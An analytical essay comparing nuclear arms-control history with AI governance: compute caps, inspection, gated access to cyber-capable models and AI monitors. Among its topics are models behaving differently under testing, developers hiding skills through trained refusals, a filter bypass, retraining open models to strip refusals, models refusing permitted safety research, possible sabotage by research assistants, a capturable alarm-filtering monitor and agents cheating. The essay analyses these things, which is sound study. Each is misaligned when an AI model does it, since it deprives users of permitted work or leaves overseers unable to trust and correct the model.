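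The abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A developer that wanted a low score could train its model to refuse attack tasks, which might hide the skill without removing it. Unlike a nuclear explosive, whose yield did not depend on whether a measuring cable was in the hole, a model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Fable 5.2 showed more signs of this awareness than three other recent Claude models.

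#### Scale of deployment

A third possibility is to limit how much a company or government uses a model for work that could serve an attack. An outsider can estimate a data center's capacity from its power supply, but needs the owner's records to learn what the chips are doing.

The amounts are also small. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million, and the attack on HAWK cost less. A limit low enough to prevent such work would be extremely hard to enforce in a data center that serves millions of customers. Limits on scale are more useful for activities that need a large share of a company's chips, such as research on stronger models.

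#### One limit for all work

The 1974 disagreement has a close parallel in proposals to slow AI development by capping the compute that companies use to improve AI. Westover and Sheffield (2026) point out in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that the simplest rule would count all of a company's work toward the cap. This rule would slow progress, be hard to game and be easy to judge.

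Westover and Sheffield nevertheless propose excluding some safety work and customer service from the compute count, so that companies could use their remaining compute well. This resembles the Soviet wish for more freedom to conduct civil explosions, and it brings back arguments about purpose. Somebody would have to decide, for example, whether a search for flaws in Linux was safety work or work toward a better attacker. Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI, and they suggest dropping the exclusion for narrow safety work if such work proves too hard to identify.

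### Compliance and secrets

Every inspection reveals more than what the inspector came to check. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) model two states, one that might secretly arm and one that monitors it. Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

Leaving out the model's discount for future benefits, monitoring deters secret cheating when

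[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects the attempt. S is the benefit of the agreement, which a cheater loses if exposed. G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. λ appears on the left because success also exposes the cheater.

With assumed values of λ = 0.2, S = 10, G = 40 and k = 2, the right side is 6 and the left side is 2 + 8τ, so monitoring must catch at least half of all attempts. If the gain from success, G, rises to 50, monitoring must catch at least three quarters. If the inspected state cannot safely allow monitoring that would catch more than 60 percent, an agreement is possible in the first case but not in the second. For AI the gain could be very large, and Daley doubts that a country would accept monitoring if it expected a lead to be decisive.

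How much an inspection reveals depends on what else is nearby. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even after it had suspended its weapons programs. In Coe and Vaynman's account, Saddam Hussein's government feared that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow it. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Civil nuclear explosions were also a fairly easy case. A data center that trains frontier models is much harder, because the same records contain both the evidence of compliance and the company's most valuable secrets.

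METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which gave it unusually deep access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers therefore have to trust METR on the most important evidence, which would probably not satisfy a rival government.

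Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. This is far more access than observers under the 1976 treaty could have had at a test hole. The plan may work for evaluators whom a company chooses and can bind by contract, but an American company seems very unlikely to give Chinese officials the same access.

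Daley proposes a requirement called filterability. Monitoring should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected party should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The 1976 protocol did this in a crude but sensible way, using a closed canister, duplicate photographs and a spare set of equipment for the host to examine. Observers could use the cable to measure the speed of the shock wave, but they learned very little from it about the device that produced the wave.

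For AI, nobody has shown that such a separation would hold against a hostile state. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but a whole inspection system would face many more. Even weekly totals of chip use might reveal how often a company starts a new experiment. Better analysis, including by AI, would extract more from the same figures. A country that fears this will release less, its rival will become less certain and ask for more, and the agreement may fail even though monitoring technology has improved.

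The most detailed recent scheme, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), would have each AI company log all its computing work in chip-hours, sort it by type and publish the totals after an independent audit. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would not withstand companies with a strong motive to cheat. They estimate that further measures could keep the error near 6 percent, but nobody has yet tried the system against a company that was hiding something. That error would be tolerable for a cap on research that uses most of a company's chips, but it would make the system useless for detecting a $1.2 million search for exploits.

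Baker suggests starting with a limited system and expanding it, because all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. The civil explosions protocol followed this pattern, but tightening it took 14 years, from 1976 to 1990. Scientists spent two decades preparing the monitoring system for the 1996 test ban. Daley warns that AI monitoring cannot take that long to develop and proposes short rounds of joint testing by governments, companies and chip makers to find out what each method detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. Speed matters more than it did for explosions because if an inspector discovers a forbidden training run only after it has ended, somebody may already have copied the model.

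## Who may use the technology

A limit on yield matters only to countries that already have nuclear explosives, so governments also had to decide who could have them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 left the devices with the five countries that had tested one before 1967, and promised the others a share of the civil benefits. AI companies make a similar decision when they choose which customers may use a model's strongest hacking abilities.

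### A service instead of a device

The treaty banned "other nuclear explosive devices" along with weapons, so joining it would require countries such as Brazil to give up a technology that American officials were then promoting as the future of civil engineering.

Article V was the compensation. The Soviet-American draft of August 1967 mentioned the benefits of peaceful explosions only in its preamble, which created no obligation. Brazil and India objected to giving up the explosives, and Mexico proposed turning the promise into a binding article. Under the final text:

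- The parties must make the benefits available to countries without nuclear weapons "on a non-discriminatory basis".
- The charge for the explosives must be as low as possible and leave out the cost of research and development.
- The work takes place under international observation.
- A country can obtain the service through an international body or directly from a nuclear state.

If a country without nuclear weapons had wanted to dig a harbor with nuclear explosives, an American or Soviet crew would have had to bring, guard and fire them, because the treaty forbids nuclear states to hand over control of such devices. The country would have received its harbor without learning how the devices worked.

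The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, prepared to act as go-between. It held technical meetings from 1970, and in 1975 it opened a small office for peaceful nuclear explosions and convened a group of governments to discuss the legal terms. Engineers studied several possible projects, including a canal across southern Thailand and another to carry seawater into Egypt's Qattara Depression. But governments never concluded the special agreement that Article V called for, and nobody carried out an international project.

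The Article V service probably went unused mainly because there were few worthwhile projects. By the time the IAEA opened its office for peaceful nuclear explosions, the United States had lost interest in civil explosions at home. Article V therefore offers little evidence on whether a country will stay content for long with a service instead of the technology. Demand for AI that finds software flaws is much stronger, so a similar bargain would be harder to sustain.

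### India's reading of "peaceful purposes"

India refused to sign the treaty, which it considered discriminatory. It already had CIRUS, a research reactor supplied by Canada that used heavy water from the United States. In return, India had promised to use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes, but the promise did not specify whether an explosion could be peaceful. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, the Canadian agreement had minimal safeguards and left India wide scope to make plutonium for explosives from the reactor's spent fuel.

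Both suppliers saw the danger years in advance. Canadian officials were "unsettled" in 1968 to discover that India might be developing a nuclear device. American officials regarded India's plans for a peaceful explosion as "tantamount" to developing a weapons capability, and in 1970 the United States told India that it would not accept the use of the heavy water for such an explosion. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, gave a similar warning in 1971. India insisted it was free to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosions.

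India's interpretation was convenient, but the nuclear powers had made it easier to defend. The United States had called its Gasbuggy explosion peaceful, so Indian officials could reasonably ask why one under the Rajasthan desert would be different.

On May 18, 1974, India set off a nuclear device made with plutonium from the CIRUS reactor and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. No civil project followed. Raja Ramanna, who had led the work, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb, and India openly tested weapons the next year.

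The Treaty of Tlatelolco bans nuclear weapons in Latin America but allows peaceful nuclear explosions. Brazil and Argentina claimed that this permitted them to develop their own nuclear explosives, while the United States argued that nobody could build one that was not also a weapon. Neither Brazil nor Argentina ever set one off, and they gave up the claim together in 1991.

### The suppliers respond

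A month after the Indian test, the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, discussed it with Canada's foreign minister, Mitchell Sharp. The Wilson Center's *The Making of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1974-1976* reports that Kissinger admitted American safeguards had been "lousy" too. Sharp asked what they should say to Argentina and Egypt, which also wanted nuclear energy, and Kissinger evidently had no answer.

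The Non-Proliferation Treaty required inspections of exported nuclear equipment but did not specifically cover know-how, and France, a major exporter, had not signed it. In late 1974 the United States began recruiting the main exporters into what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group's draft rules ruled out "peaceful nuclear explosives" for states without nuclear weapons. France feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves but agreed to take part after Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus.

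The seven founding members, which included the Soviet Union, approved guidelines in the fall of 1975. They agreed to show restraint in selling the most sensitive technology and listed items they would export only under IAEA inspection. Buyers also had to promise explicitly not to make a nuclear explosive device of any kind, which removed the ambiguity India had used.

The guidelines had no legal force, and George Vest, an American official who helped found the group, acknowledged that they could not stop a country from developing weapons on its own. The group stopped meeting in 1978 because its members disagreed about the next steps. It did not meet again until the 1990s, after the Gulf War exposed the extent of Iraq's nuclear program. Years later, it granted India an exception to its rules.

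O'Mahoney (2020) finds in *The smiling Buddha effect* that the test also led Italy, Japan and South Korea to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the shock made their nuclear suppliers willing to press them. In 1969 President Nixon had forbidden "arm twisting" of other countries over the treaty. Five days after the Indian test, Kissinger began reviewing that policy. The United States then let Italy and Japan believe that their supplies of nuclear fuel depended on whether they ratified. Canada explicitly made uranium for Italy and reactors for South Korea conditional on ratification. South Korea and Italy ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976.

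But the test also gave opponents of the treaty in Italy and Japan a reason to argue for delay. O'Mahoney does not treat supplier pressure as the only cause, and notes that Japan's main concern was a secure supply of civil nuclear energy. An earlier study by Fuhrmann found that, on average, joining the treaty did not improve a country's access to civil nuclear technology, so these three cases may have been unusual. Still, the documents show that suppliers made threats they had ruled out before 1974.

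Canada could press South Korea because South Korea still wanted Canadian reactors. Canada had much less power over India, which already had the CIRUS reactor and kept it running until 2010. An AI supplier usually has more power over its customers, because its models run on computers that it or its cloud partners control, and it can switch off access at any time.

### How AI companies vet defenders

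Anthropic itself chose the first users of Mythos Preview, through a program called Project Glasswing. On June 2, 2026, it added 150 organizations, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

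Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers. The table summarizes the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it permits | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Responding to intrusions, analyzing malicious software, checking suspected flaws | No default limit | Two days |
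| Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits and other attack tools | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organizations | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Up to 25 | None |

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether criminals could break into its patient records, and hires a small testing firm that wants to use Mythos 5.2 for the job. The firm would go through these steps:

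1. **Apply.** One administrator applies for the whole firm and supplies proof of identity and the firm's legal name, address and registration number.
2. **Show competence.** A firm without a recognized accreditation or similar credential must have been registered for at least a year and publish information about its testing services. It also needs two testers with certificates in offensive security and recent evidence of its work, such as a redacted test report.
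3. **Attest to its own security.** The firm declares that it does background checks, controls its staff's devices and uses logins that resist phishing.
4. **Receive access.** Anthropic relaxes the filters on cyber work for the people on the team that the firm named in its application. Its filters in other fields, such as biology, stay in place.
5. **Get approval to serve clients.** Working for the hospital needs a separate approval, usually as a "managed service". The firm's staff run the model, and the hospital receives only a finished report or repaired code.
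6. **Accept monitoring.** Anthropic keeps the firm's data so that it can look for misuse, and people review the warnings that its automated systems raise. It can narrow or withdraw access.

The managed service closely resembles Article V. The hospital gets the result without ever instructing the model, much as a customer for a nuclear harbor would never have touched the explosive. The testing firm's own access is more like India's CIRUS reactor, because the firm directs the technology itself after promising to use it properly. But Anthropic can watch for misuse and cut the firm off, and Canada could do neither effectively with CIRUS.

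These checks verify a user's identity better than their intent. A real firm with certified testers could still have a dishonest employee, and a thief with an employee's login would pass as that employee. Anthropic also relies on firms to attest to their own security controls. But its rules forbid particular acts in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. This avoids part of the problem with the word "peaceful", because a user who destroys a company's records cannot excuse it by calling the work defensive.

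The monitoring has a gap because some organizations are already exempt from Anthropic's data retention and can use the program for internal work without the company keeping their data. This protects their secrets but makes misuse harder to discover. A planned alternative would let eligible organizations store the records in cloud systems they control.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes a similar program, Daybreak, which has two tiers. Daybreak Blue, the starting point for most defenders, offers general models with filters adjusted for work such as finding flaws and testing patches. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for cybersecurity. Users of the more permissive tools face stricter verification, oversight and limits on scope.

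In August, OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted version of an existing model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had complained of frequent refusals from the leading companies' models. By early November, OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Cyber, but only for Daybreak Red. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) lists Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the model's users.

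Both companies sell to competing security firms, so these decisions also affect who wins business. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that competitive advantage in the industry used to come mainly from talent, data and infrastructure, but now depends partly on access to models. Article V promised equal treatment and a low price. AI companies have no similar obligation and can refuse applicants or raise their prices.

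### Access by nationality

In June 2026 the US government decided who could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models Anthropic had released on June 9. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong filters and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters and was available only to trusted Glasswing partners.

On June 12, the Commerce Department placed Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 under export controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the order applied everywhere outside the United States and to all foreign persons inside it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that it covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5,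 Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for companies, calls the order the first known American export control on a particular frontier model.

The administration and Anthropic explained the order differently. An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on Mythos, and that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report in which Amazon researchers got around the filters on Fable 5. The model identified several flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

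Anthropic says the bypass essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws in it. This is an ordinary request from a defender, but the government apparently took the model's answer as evidence of danger. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, foreigners could get this exploit from other models despite the order.

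On June 26, the government allowed a set of American organizations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 came back the next day with a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts more harmless programming work. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI faced similar pressure and was asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

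Allied governments reacted within days. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg Law's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). French President Emmanuel Macron used a G7 summit to discuss access through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Law's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts signed an open letter against the restrictions.

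AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. But the article argues that Europe lost little in the short term, because other models could do most of the same work and European governments had not yet built American models deeply into their services. It expects much greater harm if a future restriction lasts longer. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, said Europe was better off without the Anthropic models because their safeguards were too weak.

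Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* objects that the order "brands allies as adversaries" and encourages them to treat the United States the same way. In 1974 France had a related worry, that countries without a nuclear industry would see the suppliers as a cartel. Kissinger had months to negotiate with France before the suppliers agreed on anything, whereas in 2026 foreign users lost access on the evening of the order.

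Gated access is easier to enforce than Canada's agreement with India because a model can be switched off. That power also gives foreign governments a reason not to depend on such a model. A hospital in Lyon that used Fable 5 to check its software had no part in the dispute and no means of appeal. Each time a government uses this power, other countries have more reason to build their own models or adopt Chinese ones, which would leave fewer users subject to American rules.

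### The reported use by the NSA

Anthropic described Mythos 5 as a model for "defensive cybersecurity", but the NSA may already have been preparing to attack with an earlier version. In early June the Financial Times reported that the agency was using Mythos for offensive operations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. Anthropic had reportedly placed about half a dozen engineers at the NSA to adapt the model and support its use. The Decoder adds that the model could help break into networks in China or Iran.

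Other summaries of the same report are more cautious. TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* says the NSA first used the model on its own systems, then tested Microsoft's, and had since "begun exploring" offensive uses. TechSpot says it was unclear whether the model was part of any active campaign or whether the engineers were helping with live operations. WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic's Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026) says neither Anthropic nor the NSA had publicly confirmed the arrangement.

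*Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* (Antipov, 2026), an August report on a Russian security site, makes a stronger claim in its headline, that the NSA was secretly testing Mythos on networks in Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. That claim is also unconfirmed.

The evidence for access itself is better. Axios' *Scoop* on the agency had already cited two sources who said the NSA was using Mythos Preview, even though the Defense Department, which oversees the agency, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". One source said the NSA was among the Glasswing members that Anthropic had not named. Part of the government's use was plainly defensive. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) reports an American official's account of a test in which the model found weaknesses in the government's own classified systems.

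If the Financial Times account is right, "reserved for defenders" is a more accurate description of the people Anthropic trusts than of what they do. The NSA could argue that breaking into a foreign network to learn about a planned attack defends Americans. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic probably sees no conflict with its values, since the company has always stressed protecting US citizens from AI threats. The network's owner would call the same operation an attack. India's 1974 claim that its nuclear explosion was peaceful raised a similar difficulty, because India had chosen that label itself.

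Such operations would also fit poorly with the public rules. An in-house or government team that applies for Red Team Access must confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. No Chinese network operator would approve an NSA intrusion, so the agency would need separate terms, which Anthropic has not published. Anthropic also says it is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass on the capabilities or repurpose them.

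Applying for Specialized Access creates a particular problem for foreign companies. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government, and applicants must explain which tests they cannot do in the tier below. A European grid operator might therefore have to tell the US government which of its own systems it wants to practice attacking. The operator may trust the United States enough to accept this, but a company in a country with worse US relations probably would not.

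### Wide or narrow access

The strongest case for narrow access is that it gives defenders time before similar abilities spread. If the operators of banks and power grids get the model first, they can repair their software before attackers have an equally good tool. Narrow access also keeps the model from people who could not otherwise carry out a serious attack. The restrictions do not have to be perfect, since even a short delay helps a company that can patch quickly.

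Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that restriction does more harm than good. He points out that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their own software before release. Skilled attackers can already get into almost any organization without AI, so the new models help them less than they help defenders. Attackers also have a reason to avoid a closed model, whose owner can watch and block them. Saxe would make the strongest cyber abilities widely available in closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse.

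Some of this is persuasive, but an advantage in numbers helps only if the defenders act, and the backlog of unpatched flaws in open-source software suggests many defenders cannot keep up. Saxe's point about skilled attackers also leaves out unskilled ones, whom narrow access is most likely to stop. The monitoring Saxe recommends works better when the company knows who its users are, which is an argument for at least checking identities.

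The July intrusion at Hugging Face is the best evidence for wider access. In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, Ondrejka (2026) recounts how the company's security team tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events with commercial AI services. The services' filters blocked the work because the team had to submit the attackers' commands and exploits. The team then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

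Ondrejka argues that such rules bind only one side, because attackers can use stolen accounts or foreign software while American defenders wait for approval. Ondrejka is chief technology officer of Onebrief, which builds AI planning software for the military, and discloses that the company has a commercial interest in the access rules. Ondrejka also concedes that verification does not remove the danger, because an intruder can steal a verified user's credentials.

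Anthropic's Defense Access would now cover this kind of investigation, and both individuals and companies can apply. But a two-day wait is too long during an intrusion, so a company has to enroll before it needs help. Many small organizations have never heard of the program and presumably won't enroll. A security firm that already has approval and can work for them at short notice might serve them better.

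O'Shei similarly objects that large companies get the restricted model, while the volunteers whose open-source code they depend on get the resulting reports of flaws. This objection applies less to Anthropic's program, in which a volunteer can use Defense Access to check whether a suspected flaw is real. But Red Team Access, which allows users to write exploits, is open only to organizations.

Both sides have to deal with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A user can retrain such a model to remove its refusals, and nobody else sees what the user asks it to do. Saxe puts these models only a few months behind the best closed ones. The German Marshall Fund thinks Chinese models are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon, but cites reports that they can already do most of what Fable 5 does. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had more time, because India needed a reactor and a way to extract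 plutonium, and its explosion came 14 years after the CIRUS reactor started.

The value of a head start depends on its length and on how quickly defenders can fix flaws. If a piece of software has N serious flaws, its maintainers fix p of them a week, and an equally capable open-weight model appears after L weeks, then N − pL flaws remain when the access restrictions stop working. The table uses N = 100 and L = 20.

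| Who repairs the software | Fixed each week | Flaws left after 20 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| A bank with its own engineers | 10 | 0, after 10 weeks |
| A volunteer project | 1 | 80 |
| The same project with paid help | 4 | 20 |

The bank gets the full benefit of the gate without needing the whole head start. Even a 40-week head start would leave the volunteers with 60 flaws still to fix, and no company can guarantee one that long, because it does not control when its rivals release their models. It can do more to speed up repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organizations that help open-source maintainers secure their software, but credits do not supply human reviewers.

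Open-weight models also weaken the case for restricting access permanently. Once anyone can download a model as capable as Mythos 5, restricting Mythos 5 will mostly inconvenience defenders who follow the rules. Newer models may still justify restrictions, so companies could limit access to each new ability for a time and then release it more widely. Saxe goes further and wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models, because otherwise much of the world would run Chinese ones on its servers. Publishing stronger models would also give attackers more capable tools, as Saxe accepts, and the companies could never take the models back.

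## Using the technology to detect violations

Limits and access rules work only if somebody can tell when a government or company breaks them. AI may be one of the best tools for detecting violations, which gives developers another reason to build capable models. A similar argument arose around 1960, when American scientists wanted to set off nuclear explosions to learn how to detect them.

### Explosions for seismic research

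In the summer of 1958, experts from East and West met in Geneva to discuss how to police a test ban. They had data from only one contained underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7 kt Rainier test in Nevada. They recommended a worldwide network that they expected to identify 90 percent of earthquakes as strong as a 5 kt explosion. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that within months new American tests suggested the threshold was closer to 20 kt. A government panel then recommended a large research effort with chemical and nuclear explosions, which became Project Vela.

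The US State Department's *Talking Paper* explains why chemical explosives alone would not be enough. Nobody knew whether 5,000 tons of chemical explosive would produce as strong a signal as a 5 kt nuclear explosion, or the same mix of frequencies. Each such test would also have required burying 200,000 cases of TNT. The first plan called for three 5 kt explosions in Nevada: a nuclear one in hard rock, a nuclear one in tuff (a softer volcanic rock), and a chemical one in tuff. Comparing them would separate the effect of the rock from that of the explosive.

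As safeguards, the United States proposed that each country use only proven designs and only the instruments it needed to fire safely and measure the yield. The other countries could watch everything except the inside of the device. On May 3, 1960, the Soviet Union accepted a strictly limited number of joint explosions, but a month later its delegate rejected these safeguards. Soviet officials objected to the number of explosions and to the closed devices.

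According to Foreign Relations of the United States, Secretary of State Christian Herter remarked at a secret meeting on June 9 that these objections were much like the Soviet objections to Plowshare. John McCone of the Atomic Energy Commission partly agreed. He said that really useful weapons data required elaborate instruments, but that any explosion would give at least a "go-no go" result, which might be of some value to designers.

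Soviet suspicions had some basis. According to Richards and Zavales, the US Defense Department planned to add equipment for studying weapons effects to the seismic experiments. The two sides argued about opening the devices until 1961, and the joint explosions never took place. After the 1963 treaty left underground tests legal, the United States set off seven nuclear explosions for the program on its own by 1971.

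### Learning to hide an explosion

Soviet officials also objected to research on decoupling, the firing of a nuclear device in a large underground cavity to muffle its seismic signal. An explosion in solid rock melts and deforms its surroundings and sends out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, most of the energy goes into raising the gas pressure, and the walls flex and spring back.

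In early 1959 Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, calculated that decoupling could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend time and money on ways to evade it. They later admitted the theory was valid but argued that nobody had shown it would work in practice. Experiments with chemical explosives supported the theory, though they weakened the signal by less than Latter had calculated. The table gives the main results from nuclear explosions, taken from Nordyke.

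| Explosion | Yield | Setting | Seismic signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salmon, 1964 | 5.3 kt | Solid salt in Mississippi | Full strength |
| Sterling, 1966 | 0.35 kt | The cavity left by Salmon, 34 meters across | About 72 times weaker |
| Azgir, 1976 | 10 kt | A cavity about 72 meters across, left by a 64 kt explosion in 1971 | About 15 times weaker at long range, 23 times at short range |

The Soviet explosion at Azgir was less well hidden than Sterling because its cavity was small for its yield. The volume needed grows in proportion to the yield, so the radius needed grows with the cube root of the yield. Dividing each cavity's radius in meters by the cube root of the yield in kilotons gives about 24 for Sterling (17 ÷ ∛0.35) and about 17 for Azgir (36 ÷ ∛10).

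To hide a 10 kt test as well as the Sterling test was hidden, a government would need a cavity with a radius of 24 × ∛10, or about 52 meters. Its volume would be roughly 580,000 cubic meters, almost half the combined volume of the nine standing cavities that Soviet explosions left in the salt at Azgir.

Anyone planning to cheat could learn from Sterling that muffling worked very well for a small explosion, but inspectors also learned from the Sterling and Azgir experiments. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) reports that computer models fitted to Sterling predict a 50- to 65-fold reduction in the signal from Azgir, whereas distant stations measured only a 12- to 15-fold reduction. A cheat who relied on such a model would have expected far too much muffling. Stations as far away as Canada recorded the Azgir explosion, and according to news reports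 at the time, experts promptly identified it as a decoupled nuclear test.

Muffling is also less effective at high frequencies, which modern instruments fairly close to a test site can record. Fully decoupling a 10 kt explosion is calculated to reduce its seismic signal by a factor of about 70 at low frequencies, but only about 15 at ten cycles per second. The council's seismologists judged that secret decoupled tests of 1 to 10 kt were not credible for the countries that worried the United States, and that existing monitoring would probably detect them.

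So research on detection did teach concealment, but in this case it seems to have helped inspectors more. Much of the improvement in detection came without research explosions. Project Vela also set up about 125 standard seismic stations, most of them outside the United States, which recorded earthquakes and other countries' tests. In 1959 an Air Force seismologist told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5 kt explosions. Richards and Zavales put the true number at about zero.

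The purpose of a research explosion could be as hard to establish as that of a civil one. Nordyke doubts that Azgir was mainly a decoupling experiment, because it revealed little about full decoupling. Vitaly Adushkin, who directed a Russian geophysics institute, told him that engineers wanted instead to enlarge a storage cavity without shaking nearby towns.

Small signals still cause disputes. In February 2026 the United States accused China of using decoupling to hide a nuclear test at its Lop Nor site on June 22, 2020. *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) recounts that an American official cited a magnitude 2.75 event recorded by a station in Kazakhstan and called it a probable explosion. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published an ambassador's firm denial.

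CTBTO (2026), the organization that runs the test ban's monitoring network, confirmed that it had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart that day. It could not say what caused them, because the network can identify nuclear tests only if they are equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The treaty allows on-site inspections only after it enters into force.

According to the National Research Council, a seismic signal of magnitude 2.75 from the salt at Azgir could come from an explosion of roughly 30 tons in solid ground or one of about 2,000 tons in a large enough cavity. The rock at Lop Nor is different, and the council found no salt there thick enough for such a cavity, so these figures are only an illustration. But uncertainty this wide shows why a government that expects cheating and one that doesn't can read the same record differently.

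### What AI monitors read and who acts

Three uses of AI resemble seismic research in that people use a dangerous technology to help control it. The table describes them in general terms.

| Use | What the AI reads | What it looks for | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company watching its own AI agents | Commands, code and records of the agents' reasoning | Actions that break the company's rules | Software that can block an action, then staff |
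| AI that does safety research | Published research, test scores and training code | Ways to make a model behave better | Researchers who decide whether to adopt a method |
| AI that helps treaty inspectors | Chip-use records, inventories and other declared data | Signs of undeclared work | Inspectors, then governments |

Part of the danger in all three comes from the skill involved. Judging whether training code contains a forbidden step requires knowledge of how developers train models, and an AI monitor with that knowledge could help train a dangerous model.

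The other part is access. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that AI research assistants inside a leading AI company could have opportunities to sabotage the development of later systems, for instance by weakening their safeguards. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four models as coding assistants in a simulated AI company and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. But two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to take part in safety research. Companies now have much stronger models, so the result is reassuring only about the models tested.

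A company can reduce a monitor's access without making it less skilled, for example by letting it read records but not change them. Giving a monitor no power at all is difficult, though, because of the number of alarms staff would receive. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful, and a monitor catches 95 percent of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Staff would get about 10,000 false alarms a day and nine or ten real ones.

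If a second model filters the alarms and passes on only 1 percent of the false ones, about 100 false alarms remain, which a small team could read. But the staff would see only the alarms it passes on, so anyone who gained control of that model could hide an incident without tampering with the agents.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used a two-stage arrangement of this kind to watch AI agents doing safety research. One monitor scanned the complete record of each of 1,601 attempts, including the agent's reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every record the monitor flagged. The review confirmed cheating in 39 attempts (2.4 percent), none of which became a reported result.

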